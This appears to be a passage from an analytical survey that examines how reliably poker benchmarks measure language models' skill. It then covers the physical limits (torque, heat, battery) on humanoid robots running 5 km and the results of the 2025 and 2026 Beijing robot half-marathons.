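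The clearest result was the last-place finish of Meta's Llama 4, which voluntarily entered more than 60% of hands, rarely folded and lost its entire $100,000. The top three models together won $99,128. If the site took no fee, the other eight models together would have made a net profit equal to Llama's loss, an average of $12,500 each or 16.5 bb/100. That average would be three times the win rate of a strong professional.

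*LLM Poker Arena*, a hobby project from January 2026, had an even weaker field. Six models played 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands, one for each pair, and GPT-5 came first with 143 bb/100. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, because even with a standard deviation of 24 bb per hand, the value for DeepStack's uncorrected results, the standard error over GPT-5's 5,000 hands is 34 bb/100. But GPT-5's opponents lost nearly twice as fast as they would have by folding every hand, which loses at most 75 bb/100 in a two-player game. Players had to buy new chips 368 times, about once every 41 hands.

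### Repeating the deals

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) controls the luck of the deal much better. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, had 17 of them play 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, in games of 100 hands. A player started each game with 100 big blinds and could not buy more. At 10 bb per hand, luck typically moves a player's result over 100 hands by

10 × √100 = 100 bb

which is the whole starting stack. Vals AI found as much in practice: the model that came first under one seating went broke early under another.

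The company therefore began with 100 games between ten models, using ten fixed shuffles of the deck and ten random seatings for each shuffle. This is a version of duplicate play for a full table, though random seatings don't give every model every seat equally often. Models that joined later played at least 50 games each, a fifth of which reused earlier shuffles with the new model replacing an old one.

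Vals AI ranks the models with TrueSkill, a Microsoft rating system that uses finishing order to estimate each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. This keeps one enormous pot from dominating the rating, but it also ignores how much a model won. GPT-5.2 led with 1,131.8 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,090.3. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's default allowance for luck, GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. Some results in the middle of the ranking are odd. For example, GPT-5.1 finished seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5, which could be a real decline or noise. Llama 4 again did badly because it played too many hands and played them too timidly.

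HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) has models play each set of deals from every position and reports the raw win rate alongside the duplicate win rate. It records timeouts and invalid actions separately and excludes them from the main ranking, so readers can see whether a model lost because it played badly or because it failed to return its answer in the right form.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, rank language models at two-player no-limit hold'em and held a knockout between the ranking's top eight. Kelly (2026) announced both in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. They streamed the knockout over three days with professional players as commentators. The knockout is much weaker evidence than the ranking, because a model that wins 60% of its matches against each of the others has only a 22% chance of winning the three in a row needed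 for the title. Kelly calls the platform independent, although Google's Gemini models compete on it.

### A fixed opponent

In all these contests, a model's score depends on the other entrants. The GTO Wizard Benchmark avoids this by having every model play the same near-equilibrium program, GTO Wizard AI. It also uses AIVAT to correct for luck. Provost and colleagues sent each model a text with its cards, the stacks, the legal actions and all the bets so far, and asked for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. The models had no calculators or other tools. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915. At that price, the 116,000 hands needed to detect a professional's edge without AIVAT would cost about $44,000.

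These are some of the results, in bb/100:

| Player | Corrected result | Standard error | Chips won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
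| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Always call | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
| Random actions | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |
| Always all-in | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 won chips only through luck, and after the correction for luck, every model loses. The top three are too close to rank, but GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost four standard errors apart. GPT-4 lost about twice as fast as a player who folds every hand, and OpenAI's models closed most of the gap to break-even in less than three years. GPT-5.4 lost 40 bb/100 less when it reasoned before acting. Because the model, opponent and prompt stayed the same, this comparison is some of the best evidence here about what improves play.

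Part of the remaining loss comes from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about its own hand roughly 2% of the time, usually about whether its two cards shared a suit. GPT-4 once miscounted three fives among the shared cards as five. These errors count in a test of poker, since misreading a hand loses chips, but if the test is meant to measure reasoning with hidden information, they are more like the poor reading that makes students fail a subject exam in Messick's example.

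GTO Wizard has a commercial interest in these results, and advertises on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that it has tested every major model and "None have won". The company also deals the cards, supplies the probabilities for AIVAT and calculates the scores. Unbiased corrections should help the challengers about as often as they hurt them. Across all 19 players in the paper, the corrected results are on average 1.7 bb/100 better for the challenger than the chip counts, with a standard error of about 6, so there is no sign that the corrections favor GTO Wizard's program. Replication by someone with no stake in the program would still be useful, as would tests against an opponent that adapts.

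The newest models with poker scores in a published paper are GPT-5.5, at −13.2 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.7, at −17.0, both reported by Li and colleagues in May 2026. GPT-5.5 isn't measurably better than GPT-5.3, since the standard error of the difference is about 4. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores on abstract puzzles, includes many models released since then, among them GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 in November 2026 alone. The published poker scores don't cover these models, and GPT-4's successors improved too quickly to assume that the newer models still lose.

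### Grok's two results

Grok came third of nine on PokerBattle.ai, with a profit of 38 bb/100. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* identifies this model as Grok 4, so it seems to be the same model that lost 60 bb/100 in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, though perhaps with different reasoning settings. That loss was only 4.6 bb/100 smaller than the loss from folding every hand, and the standard error of the difference is 7.9 bb/100.

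The two win rates are 98 bb/100 apart. If the standard deviation on PokerBattle.ai was 10 bb per hand, the combined standard error is about 18 bb/100, and luck alone almost certainly can't explain the gap. Even if the standard deviation was 20 bb per hand, the gap would be nearly three standard errors.

The number of seats explains a lot of it. At a nine-seat table, a player pays one small and one big blind every nine hands, so folding everything costs 1.5 bb per nine hands, or 16.7 bb/100. In a two-player game the blinds come round every two hands. There the folding player lost 64.6 bb/100 (slightly less than 75, because GTO Wizard AI sometimes gave up its own hand first). A cautious player can wait for good cards at a full table and can't afford to with one opponent. Llama's losses explain some more:

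| Source of the gap | bb/100 |
|---|---|
| Higher cost of folding with two players | 48 |
| Average gain from Llama's losses | 16.5 |
| Remainder | 33.5 |
| Total | 98 |

This breakdown is rough, since the parts interact and Grok may have taken more than its share of Llama's losses. The remainder is just under two standard errors. Some of it could be luck, but some surely comes from the other seven opponents, which were also far weaker than GTO Wizard AI. The models on PokerBattle.ai had statistics on how often each opponent entered pots and raised, and the better models used them to target loose players. The benchmark gives a model only the current hand, against an opponent with no such habits to exploit, so it would not measure any skill Grok had at finding weak players.

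Gemini 2.5 Pro also played in both contests. It made a smaller profit than Grok on PokerBattle.ai but lost 21 bb/100 less in the benchmark, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. The format and opponents changed for both models, so that change alone doesn't explain why they swapped places, but luck might. Because Gemini also made a profit on PokerBattle.ai, Grok's lead there was less than 38 bb/100, or under 1.7 standard errors. The single pot in which Gemini put in 500 big blinds with queens accounts for 13 bb/100.

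The benchmark is clearly better evidence than PokerBattle.ai for ranking Grok and Gemini as two-player opponents of a strong program. It isn't clearly better for predicting how either would do in the World Series Main Event, which has mostly nine-seat tables and many amateurs, because PokerBattle.ai resembled that event much more closely. PokerBattle.ai had too few hands, which more money could fix, but adding two-player hands to the benchmark would not show how a model handles a full table.

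### Scoring decisions instead of winnings

Another way to remove luck is to grade the decisions themselves. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives models 11,000 fixed poker situations, so later cards can't affect the score. Provost and colleagues object that the situations are hand-picked and don't cover the full range of the game.

Testing a model on something other than playing can also give a misleading picture of its poker skill. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, Silver asked o3 to deal and narrate an eight-player hand and found that it got "pretty much everything wrong". The same model later won on PokerBattle.ai. Inventing eight players' cards, bets and characters is a different task from choosing one action with one hand, and it requires far more bookkeeping.

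*Poker Arena*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, scores seven language models on chips won and on nine aspects of play, such as bet sizing and awareness of position. The models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips and finished first in 14 sessions but ranked fifth on the average of the nine ratings. The researchers conclude that ranking the models by a single number misjudges them.

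Opus won 14 of the 50 sessions. If all seven models played every session and were equally good, a given model would have about a 1% chance of winning 14 or more, and there would be about a 6% chance that at least one of the seven did. Luck is therefore a possible explanation for Opus's lead, but not a very good one. The average rating could just as well be misleading, because it weights all nine aspects equally, while a player who is excellent in the few largest pots can do well despite mediocre play elsewhere. A skill rating also needs validating, for example by checking whether it predicts winnings in later sessions.

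### When a model may use a solver

PokerSkill, the system that Li and colleagues built, gives a language model written help during the hand. Ordinary software first reads the cards and bets and labels the situation, which prevents the misreadings described above. It then selects the relevant advice from a library by expert players, covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, and rules out actions that the experts consider unreasonable. The model chooses among the rest. Against GTO Wizard AI, this cut the losses by about half or more:

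| Model | Alone, bb/100 | With PokerSkill, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

The improvement is more than two standard errors for the first two models and about one for the third. All three now lose less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. Li and colleagues call their system "solver-free", meaning that it never runs a solver (a program that calculates equilibrium strategies) while playing. But the experts had studied solvers for years, and their library includes tables of how often to play each starting hand at equilibrium, so the model receives much of the solvers' work in written form. Li and colleagues also report that the rules alone aren't a strong strategy, so the model does contribute something.

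Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* that models lose to traditional poker programs and often reason their way to one action and then take another. Training a model on examples and rewarding good reasoning steps made its explanations read better but didn't make its play accurate enough. They therefore built ToolPoker, a system in which the model calls a solver directly for the action and then explains it.

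The solver has a very large effect on the scores. Wizwand's *Poker Gameplay Performance on Leduc Hold'em*, a table compiled from the paper, gives average scores against four other programs in Leduc hold'em, the tiny research game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored −73 alone, −40.5 after the extra training and +6.8 with the solver. OpenAI's much stronger o4-mini scored −2.6 without help. The small model's +6.8 mostly measures the solver, because the model's job was to describe the situation correctly to the solver, recognise when to ask and pass on the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model understands poker better than o4-mini.

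One could test what the language model adds by keeping the solver and swapping the model. If a weak and a strong model then did equally well, the choice of model wouldn't matter. The PokerSkill results are weak evidence for this, since the three models are 7 bb/100 apart without help and 3 apart with it, but the standard errors are large enough that the narrowing could be due to chance.

Whether a language model should be allowed to use a solver depends on what the contest is meant to test. The AI Impacts milestone allows any method, so a language model with a solver would count, as would a solver alone. A test of whether general-purpose models have learned to reason about hidden information has to exclude solvers.

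dev.fun (2026), a company that runs contests between AI agents, tried to serve both purposes in a competition also named Poker Arena. Its open track allowed any model and any tool, including solvers. Its research track fixed the poker engine and the language model so that entrants would compete "on poker skill alone". But if everyone has the same model, the differences come from the instructions, memory and surrounding software that people built for it, so the track compares the builders.

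Each agent also played few hands, despite the size of the contest. More than 30,000 agents played 1.2 million hands at six-seat tables in the first week, an average of 240 hands per agent. With so few hands, the standard error of each agent's win rate was 65 bb/100. If all 30,000 had been equally good, the luckiest would still have appeared to be winning around 260 bb/100.

In other contests, language models write programs to play poker instead of playing it themselves. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues describe one such contest in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, in which the programs played one another at six-seat tables. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best ones. This tests programming as well as knowledge of poker, and a model that misreads its cards in one hand out of fifty could still write a program that never misreads them. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar,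 2026) describes a similar event for students at Harvard in November 2026. The investor who proposed it argued that models can now write most code, and he wanted a contest that would reward the students' creativity instead.

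## What physically limits a running robot

A robot's hardware may make it lose a 5 km race however good its controller is. The fastest human runners cover 5 km of road in a little under 13 minutes, which is about 6.5 m/s. To beat them, a robot has to hold that speed for the whole distance while carrying its own motors and battery.

### Strides and leg length

Running speed is the product of two quantities:

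speed = stride length × stride frequency

*SPRINT* (Wei, Huang et al., 2026) trained a running controller for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid that anyone can buy, using five recorded human motions adapted to the robot's proportions. The slowest motion moves at 0.66 m/s and the fastest at 3.40 m/s, with 0.68 and 1.58 strides (two steps each) per second. Dividing speed by frequency gives stride lengths of 0.97 m and 2.15 m, so length and frequency both slightly more than double. To reach 6.5 m/s with 2.15 m strides, the robot would need about three strides per second, nearly twice the frequency of the fastest recording.

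Leg length limits walking speed through the Froude number:

Fr = v² / (g × L)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and L is the length of the leg. When a person walks, the hip moves over the planted foot in an arc of radius L. Staying on that arc takes a downward acceleration of v²/L, and gravity supplies no more than g. If Fr exceeds 1, the body flies off the arc and the foot leaves the ground. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) gives a leg length of about 95 cm for the winning robot, made by the phone company Honor. With legs that long, the fastest possible walk is

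√(9.81 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1 m/s

That is less than half the required speed, so the robot has to run.

The Froude number sets no such ceiling on running, but it helps to compare robots of different sizes. Two machines of the same shape that move in the same way have equal Froude numbers, so their speeds should differ by the square root of the ratio of their leg lengths. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, used one training method on two humanoids and timed each over 100 m. The first, 1.8 m tall, took 14 seconds and averaged 7.14 m/s. The second, 1.36 m tall, took 22 seconds and averaged 4.55 m/s. If their legs are in proportion to their heights, the smaller robot should have managed

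7.14 × √(1.36 / 1.8) ≈ 6.2 m/s

Leg length therefore explains only a little over a third of the gap. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller robot's lower speed to its weaker motors.

### Torque, speed and impact

In every step, one leg has to stop the body from falling and push it back up while the other swings forward. De (2026), an engineer who designs legged robots, explains in *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon* why both tasks get harder with speed. A foot can push only while the body passes over it, so a faster robot has less time to push and needs more torque at the knee. Longer strides and quicker swings need more torque and power at the hip.

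The faster a motor turns, the less torque it can deliver. In the simplest model, torque falls in a straight line:

available torque = peak torque × (1 − joint speed / no-load speed)

The taller robot's leg joints have a peak torque of 330 newton metres (Nm). Their no-load speed, which is how fast they turn when driving nothing, is 19.15 radians per second, or about three turns per second. If the robot's legs are 0.9 m long, the hip of the standing leg has to turn at roughly 7.14 / 0.9 = 7.9 radians per second when the robot runs at 7.14 m/s. Assuming torque falls linearly with speed, the hip can then deliver about 193 Nm.

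Doubling the gear ratio raises the peak torque at a standstill to 660 Nm but halves the no-load speed to 9.6 radians per second. At the racing speed of 7.9 radians per second, only about 113 Nm remains, which is less than with the original gearing. No controller can change the gear ratio during the race.

At the highest speed Huang and colleagues tested on the real robot, its hips and knees worked at about 99% of their torque limits and its ankles at about 90%. When the researchers relaxed those limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. Running this close to the limit also leaves little torque for recovering from a stumble. They pushed the simulated robot backwards 50 times and sideways 50 times at several speeds. At 5.5 m/s it recovered from every push, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of the backward pushes and 72% of the sideways ones.

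Each landing strains a running robot's joints, and at 1.5 m per step, a 5 km race involves more than 3,300 landings. When a foot hits the ground, the impact pushes the joint to turn suddenly, and the gears have to spin up the motor's rotor. The rotor's effective inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so high gearing puts a much larger shock on the gear teeth. Heavier gears or softer feet can reduce the damage, but heavier gears add weight to the leg and softer feet can waste energy.

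### Heat

A motor produces heat whenever it produces torque, even if the joint stands still. De describes this with the motor constant K, where τ is the torque and Q is the heat produced per second:

K = τ / √Q

Q = τ² / K²

Doubling the torque therefore produces four times the heat. In De's approximation, K grows with the square root of the motor's mass, so a motor twice as heavy produces half the heat for the same torque. But the robot then needs more torque to carry the heavier motor.

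Because heat accumulates, a robot can reach speeds that it can't hold. Wei and colleagues report a peak of 6 m/s on the G1. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that in races in August 2026, the same model averaged only 4.1 m/s over 100 m and 3.2 m/s over 1,500 m, and that heat limited its speed in every event. The robot's firmware shuts the motors down when their electronics reach about 130 °C. Before the team made any changes, this happened after about 50 m of running.

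In the 1,500 m, the temperature rose from 53 °C to 119 °C in nearly eight minutes. In the 100 m, it rose from 52 °C to 120 °C in 22 seconds, and a limiter the team had added began to slow the robot. The robot ran less than one and a half times as fast in the sprint, but the temperature rose about 20 times as quickly. Speed explains only part of the difference, because the team had trained a separate sprint controller with a weaker penalty for hip torque.

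A 5 km race is long enough to make this a serious problem. At record pace, the robot would have to run more than 30 times as long as the G1 did before its limiter cut in, and at a higher speed. Bigger motors and better cooling help. Honor's robot had liquid cooling, according to PBS.

### The energy budget

Engineers compare the efficiency of moving machines by the cost of transport, which has no units:

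cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

Weight here is a force, mass times g. Since power is energy per second,

power = cost of transport × mass × g × speed

A 50 kg robot that runs at 7 m/s with a cost of 0.5 draws

0.5 × 50 × 9.81 × 7 ≈ 1,700 W

A half-marathon at that speed takes about 50 minutes, and the robot uses 1.4 kWh in that time. Good lithium-ion batteries store about 250 Wh per kilogram, so it needs a battery of about 6 kg.

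Dividing the battery's mass by the robot's mass gives a simpler formula, in which e is the energy stored per kilogram (250 Wh, or 900,000 joules):

battery's share of total mass = cost of transport × g × distance / e

The robot's mass and speed cancel out. For a given cost of transport, a light robot and a heavy one need the same share of their mass in batteries, and running slower reduces that share only if it lowers the cost of transport.

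The 0.5 is only an illustration. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, puts today's humanoids above 0.7 and people at 0.2. For Honda's ASIMO, the best-known humanoid of the 2000s, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, estimated 3.2. These are the batteries that a 50 kg robot would need at each cost:

| Cost of transport | 5 km | Half-marathon |
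|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (people, walking) | 0.5 kg | 2.3 kg |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 1.4 kg | 5.7 kg |
| 0.7 (humanoids in 2025, at best) | 1.9 kg | 8.0 kg |
| 3.2 (ASIMO) | 8.7 kg | 36.8 kg |

A 50 kg robot that used as much energy per kilogram and kilometre as ASIMO would need less than 9 kg of battery to run the 5 km in the AI Impacts survey. That is awkward but not impossible, so ASIMO's energy use does not show that no controller could have won with such a body. Over a half-marathon, the same robot would have 13 kg left after its battery for its legs, motors, frame and computer.

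Even for the half-marathon, the conclusion is premature, because the figure of 3.2 depends on ASIMO's speed as well as its body. Collins and colleagues calculated it from the robot's weight, its battery and the claim that it could walk at 1.6 km/h for half an hour. (The inputs they list give 3.4.) At that pace, ASIMO drew 768 W on average. If 200 W of this went to the computer and other electronics, they added 0.9 to the figure at walking pace but would add only 0.06 at 7 m/s. For this reason, *X2-N* (2026), a paper on a humanoid with legs and wheels, includes a test of the power its robot draws while standing still. But fast running also brings harder landings and higher torques, which could raise the figure again.

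The controller also affected the figure. Honda designed ASIMO's control for stability and smoothness, and Collins and colleagues suspected that the robot's motors spent most of their energy alternately doing work and absorbing it. They described a 12.7 kg walker from Cornell University that avoided this by never using its motors as brakes. It used 11 W, and its cost of transport was 0.2, the same as a person's. But it could do little except walk forward, and its body also differed from ASIMO's. Hardware alone can make a large difference. A 7 kg walker from Delft produced about as much mechanical power as the Cornell one, 3 W, but used 36 W because its artificial muscles ran on compressed gas.

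ASIMO's battery provides a better argument. It stored 384 Wh, and ASIMO weighed 510 newtons, so the highest cost at which it could finish a half-marathon is

384 × 3,600 / (510 × 21,100) ≈ 0.13

That is well below a walking person's cost of transport. ASIMO as built would almost certainly have stopped before the finish with any controller. Over 5 km, the same calculation allows a cost of transport of 0.54, still lower than the survey reports for humanoids two decades later.

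Battery energy limits current robots much less. The taller robot weighed 60 kg in its timed sprint. At 7.14 m/s and a cost of transport of 0.7, it would draw about 2.9 kW, finish 5 km in 700 seconds and need 2.3 kg of battery. The 0.7 comes from a discussion of walking, and running could well take more energy, but even twice as much would require less than 5 kg of battery. Over 5 km, torque and heat are therefore likely to limit a modern humanoid before its battery does.

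### What a better controller gets out of the same body

All these limits depend partly on how the robot moves, and researchers have changed them considerably with software alone. In the clearest example, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, had a four-legged Unitree Go2 carry 5 kg at about 1 m/s. With an ordinary learned controller, it overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. A controller trained to manage heat let it walk for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty. Its hottest motor was then still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature.

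Most learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good ones. This works badly for controlling heat, because a motor takes minutes to warm up and the learning algorithm only connects actions with consequences over a much shorter time. Ségas and colleagues solved this by predicting the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept moving in the same way. Because this prediction changes within a single stride, they could reward the program for lowering the highest predictions. The program learned to spread the load over more motors without receiving a temperature reading.

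Someone who had timed only the first controller would have concluded that the Go2's motors couldn't carry this load for more than about a kilometre. A ninefold gain is unlikely in a race, because a sprint at 99% of the torque limits leaves far less freedom to redistribute the load than walking at 1 m/s. Heat management can also reduce performance. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports that its controller kept the motors cool under a 3 kg load but used cautious postures even when the motors were cold, which made slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) therefore adds a second controller that adjusts the first according to how warm the motors are. A racing robot needs something similar, because its motors should be nearly too hot to continue when it reaches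 the finish.

Software can also reduce the energy a robot uses. *ECO* (2026) describes a controller that learned to make BRUCE, a small humanoid, walk under a limit on energy use. The controller needed less torque than two others on the same robot. BRUCE also swayed less and stepped more lightly, which should be easier on the joints. In *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2025) used efficiency to reach higher speeds. They searched for the most efficient gait at each speed for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and used the results to set a world record for two-legged robots over 100 m.

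In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the design of the controller affected the robot's top speed. They tested several kinds of neural network on the same simulated robot, with a target speed of 6.5 m/s. A plain network that received the last few sensor readings as one long list levelled off near 6.0 m/s, while four networks built to detect patterns over time reached the target. Over 5 km, that difference in speed adds up to 64 seconds.

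The networks differed even more when turning, although the motors were the same each time. One of the four fell when told to turn at 6.5 m/s, and the best one ran circles with a radius of 24 m. When Huang and colleagues trained the best network with a conventional reward for turning, it needed a radius of 147 m, which is far too wide for a street corner.

### What a physical limit can prove

A physical limit can show that the AI didn't cause a failure only if the limit applies to every controller that could run on the robot. ASIMO's battery comes close to such a limit, because completing the challenge on it would have required an implausibly low cost of transport. The Go2's 19 minutes only appeared to be a limit.

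It is harder to tell what limits a robot whose motors reach 99% of their torque limits. Huang and colleagues conclude that torque, not their learning method, now limits their robot's top speed. That is probably right for its current gait, but the torque a robot needs at a given speed depends on its gait, just as a person's thighs tire sooner when running with bent knees. Inami and colleagues found that their simulated G1 hit its hip torque limit when it learned to run without human examples, and did so less when they added recordings of human sprinters. A different gait might therefore let the taller robot run faster with the same motors, although the simulations with relaxed limits show that stronger motors would also help.

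It can be unclear whether a failure was physical. In one race, Inami and colleagues' robot ran diagonally across its lane and fell after about five seconds. Its lane detection had looked abnormal before the start, which suggests a software failure, but the team suspects that a fall in practice that morning had bent the camera mount. They could not confirm this.

Success is even harder to attribute to hardware or software. When a robot beats the fastest humans, its body and controller were both good enough, but the result doesn't show which of them had improved. Inami and colleagues' G1 first shut down at 50 m. It finished a 1,500 m race after they penalised torque in training, limited speed as the motors warmed up, and attached metal plates to carry heat away. They did not run extensive tests without each change, because a fall could have damaged the robot, so nobody knows how much of the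 improvement came from software. The 14-second sprint also combined hardware and software, with powerful motors, a robot 10 kg lighter than the standard version, and a controller that could use nearly all the available torque. The robot would probably have been slower with the plain network.

In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, Alan Fern, one of the researchers behind Cassie's record, says Honor's win reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than a significant scientific advance. The robot's long legs and liquid cooling fit that view, but good hardware doesn't show that the software contributed little.

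## What the humanoid robot races of 2025 and 2026 showed

Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the Chinese capital, held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. The winner finished the 21.1 km course in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. On 19 April 2026, a different robot won the second race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That was almost seven minutes faster than the human world record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before.

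### The 2025 race

Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre (X-Humanoid), won the first race. Only six robots finished. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) reports that 20 teams started, while Smithsonian Magazine reports 21 contestants.

The rules let teams steer by remote control, change batteries, and send in a fresh robot for a ten-minute penalty, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!* TechNode (2025) reports that Tiangong Ultra changed batteries three times, but Fortune (2025) mentions one fall and three batteries, which would mean only two changes. The robot kept its own balance, but a person with a signalling device on his lower back ran ahead and chose the route, and the robot copied his movements.

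Its average speed was

21,097.5 m / 9,642 s ≈ 2.2 m/s

which is slower than the theoretical limit for walking on legs of 95 cm. TechNode gives its top speed as 12 km/h, or 3.3 m/s. At that speed, without a single stop, it would have finished in about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Battery changes, the fall and cautious running therefore cost it about 55 minutes at most, and a perfect run would still have taken twice as long as the winning run of 2026.

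### How the fastest robot lost in 2026

The first robot across the line in 2026 took 48:19 but did not win. It came from Honor, the phone company, and an operator steered it by remote control. The winner was an Honor robot of the same model, called Lightning, that navigated by itself. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the organisers put both kinds of robot in one ranking but multiplied the times of the remotely controlled ones by 1.2:

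48:19 × 1.2 = 57:59

The race's scoring put the fastest robot behind three autonomous Lightnings, which took 50:26, about 51 minutes and about 53 minutes. Its scored time was also 39 seconds slower than Kiplimo's human record.

The choice of 1.2 matters less for first place than it might seem, because a much smaller multiplier would have been enough:

50:26 / 48:19 ≈ 1.044

Any multiplier above 1.044 reverses the order of the two robots. With the multiplier of 1.2, a robot with an operator would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win. The Belt and Road Portal quotes Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics as saying that the organisers chose the multiplier to encourage research on autonomous navigation. Nobody seems to have intended it as an estimate of how much an operator helps.

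Other rules kept people away from the robots. *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (孙, 2025), a report on the organisers' press conference, states that operators had to stay in their vehicles unless it was necessary to get out, and that nobody could follow a robot on foot. *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (李, 2026) reports that autonomous teams could still intervene in four kinds of situation. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and noted violations, penalties and battery changes. The organisers' account of the result doesn't mention whether the winner changed its battery.

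### What the operator's steering was worth

The two Honor robots were the same model, and both balanced under automatic control. An operator controlled only the direction and speed of one of them. Comparing the two therefore excludes differences in motors, cooling and balance, and isolates navigation (detecting the edges of the course, choosing a line through the bends and setting a speed).

The autonomous robot was 127 seconds, or 4.4%, slower, partly because it hit a barricade near the finish, fell, and needed people to help it up. The collision probably belongs in the comparison, because avoiding barricades is part of navigation, but the time the helpers took does not.

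Even the remaining gap of 127 seconds is weak evidence that the operator was better than the software. The three autonomous Lightnings had the same body and the same kind of steering, but they finished about two and a half minutes apart. The teams may also have chosen different target speeds. With only one fast remote run to compare, one can say at most that replacing the operator with software added a few percent to the finishing time on this course.

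Reliability was similar too. Tao, Chen and Niu (2026), in *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, report that 47 of 102 teams finished, 18 of them autonomous and 29 under remote control. About 40% of the teams, or roughly 41, had entered as autonomous:

autonomous: 18 / 41 ≈ 44% finished

remote control: 29 / 61 ≈ 48% finished

The better teams may have preferred the autonomous category, which would hide some of the difficulty of navigating without an operator.

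### Whether the running milestone is met

The winning robot averaged 6.97 m/s over the half-marathon, a pace that covers 5 km in 11:57. That is 52 seconds faster than the men's 5 km road record of 12:49, which Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set in Barcelona in 2021, and the robot held it for more than four times the distance.

The robot may have run at an uneven pace, but it must have covered at least one 5 km stretch faster than the record. The course contains four consecutive 5 km stretches and another 1.1 km. If each stretch had taken 12:37 or longer, the first 20 km alone would have taken at least 50:28. The robot finished the whole race in 50:26, so at least one stretch took less than 12:37. A running start may have helped on that stretch, but only by a few seconds.

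The conditions were in some ways easier than those of an ordinary street race. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that robots and people followed the same route in separate lanes, so Lightning never had to pass or avoid a human runner. Sharing the street would add a risk of collisions, though a robot that led from the start would have few people to avoid. Lightning also didn't race the record holder, and the fastest man in Beijing that day, Zhao Haijie, took 1:07:47.

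A more serious doubt is how much the robot knew about the course beforehand. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes a full rehearsal a week earlier, with more than 70 teams, that included route navigation. Following a route from a stored map is much easier than finding the way through unfamiliar streets. The Next Web credits Lightning with "multi-sensor fusion and real-time decision-making algorithms", which could describe a robot with or without a stored map. But human runners also study a course before a big race, and the survey doesn't require an unfamiliar one.

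The course ran along city roads with slopes, curves, narrow sections and more than ten types of terrain, so the robots faced harder conditions than they would on a flat laboratory track.

The help Lightning received after its fall would matter more if the milestone were a half-marathon. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that robots crashed throughout the competition and that teams could pick up their autonomous robots afterward. Lightning fell near the finish, so its fastest 5 km very probably didn't include the fall.

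A capability should also be reliable, and more than half the teams failed to finish. A shorter race gives a robot less time to break down. If the risk were the same in every kilometre, the chance that an average entrant would complete 5 km would be

0.46^(5/21.1) ≈ 0.83

The three autonomous Lightnings on the podium all beat the human record, which suggests that the model was better than the average entrant. But the podium is a biased sample because it includes only robots that finished.

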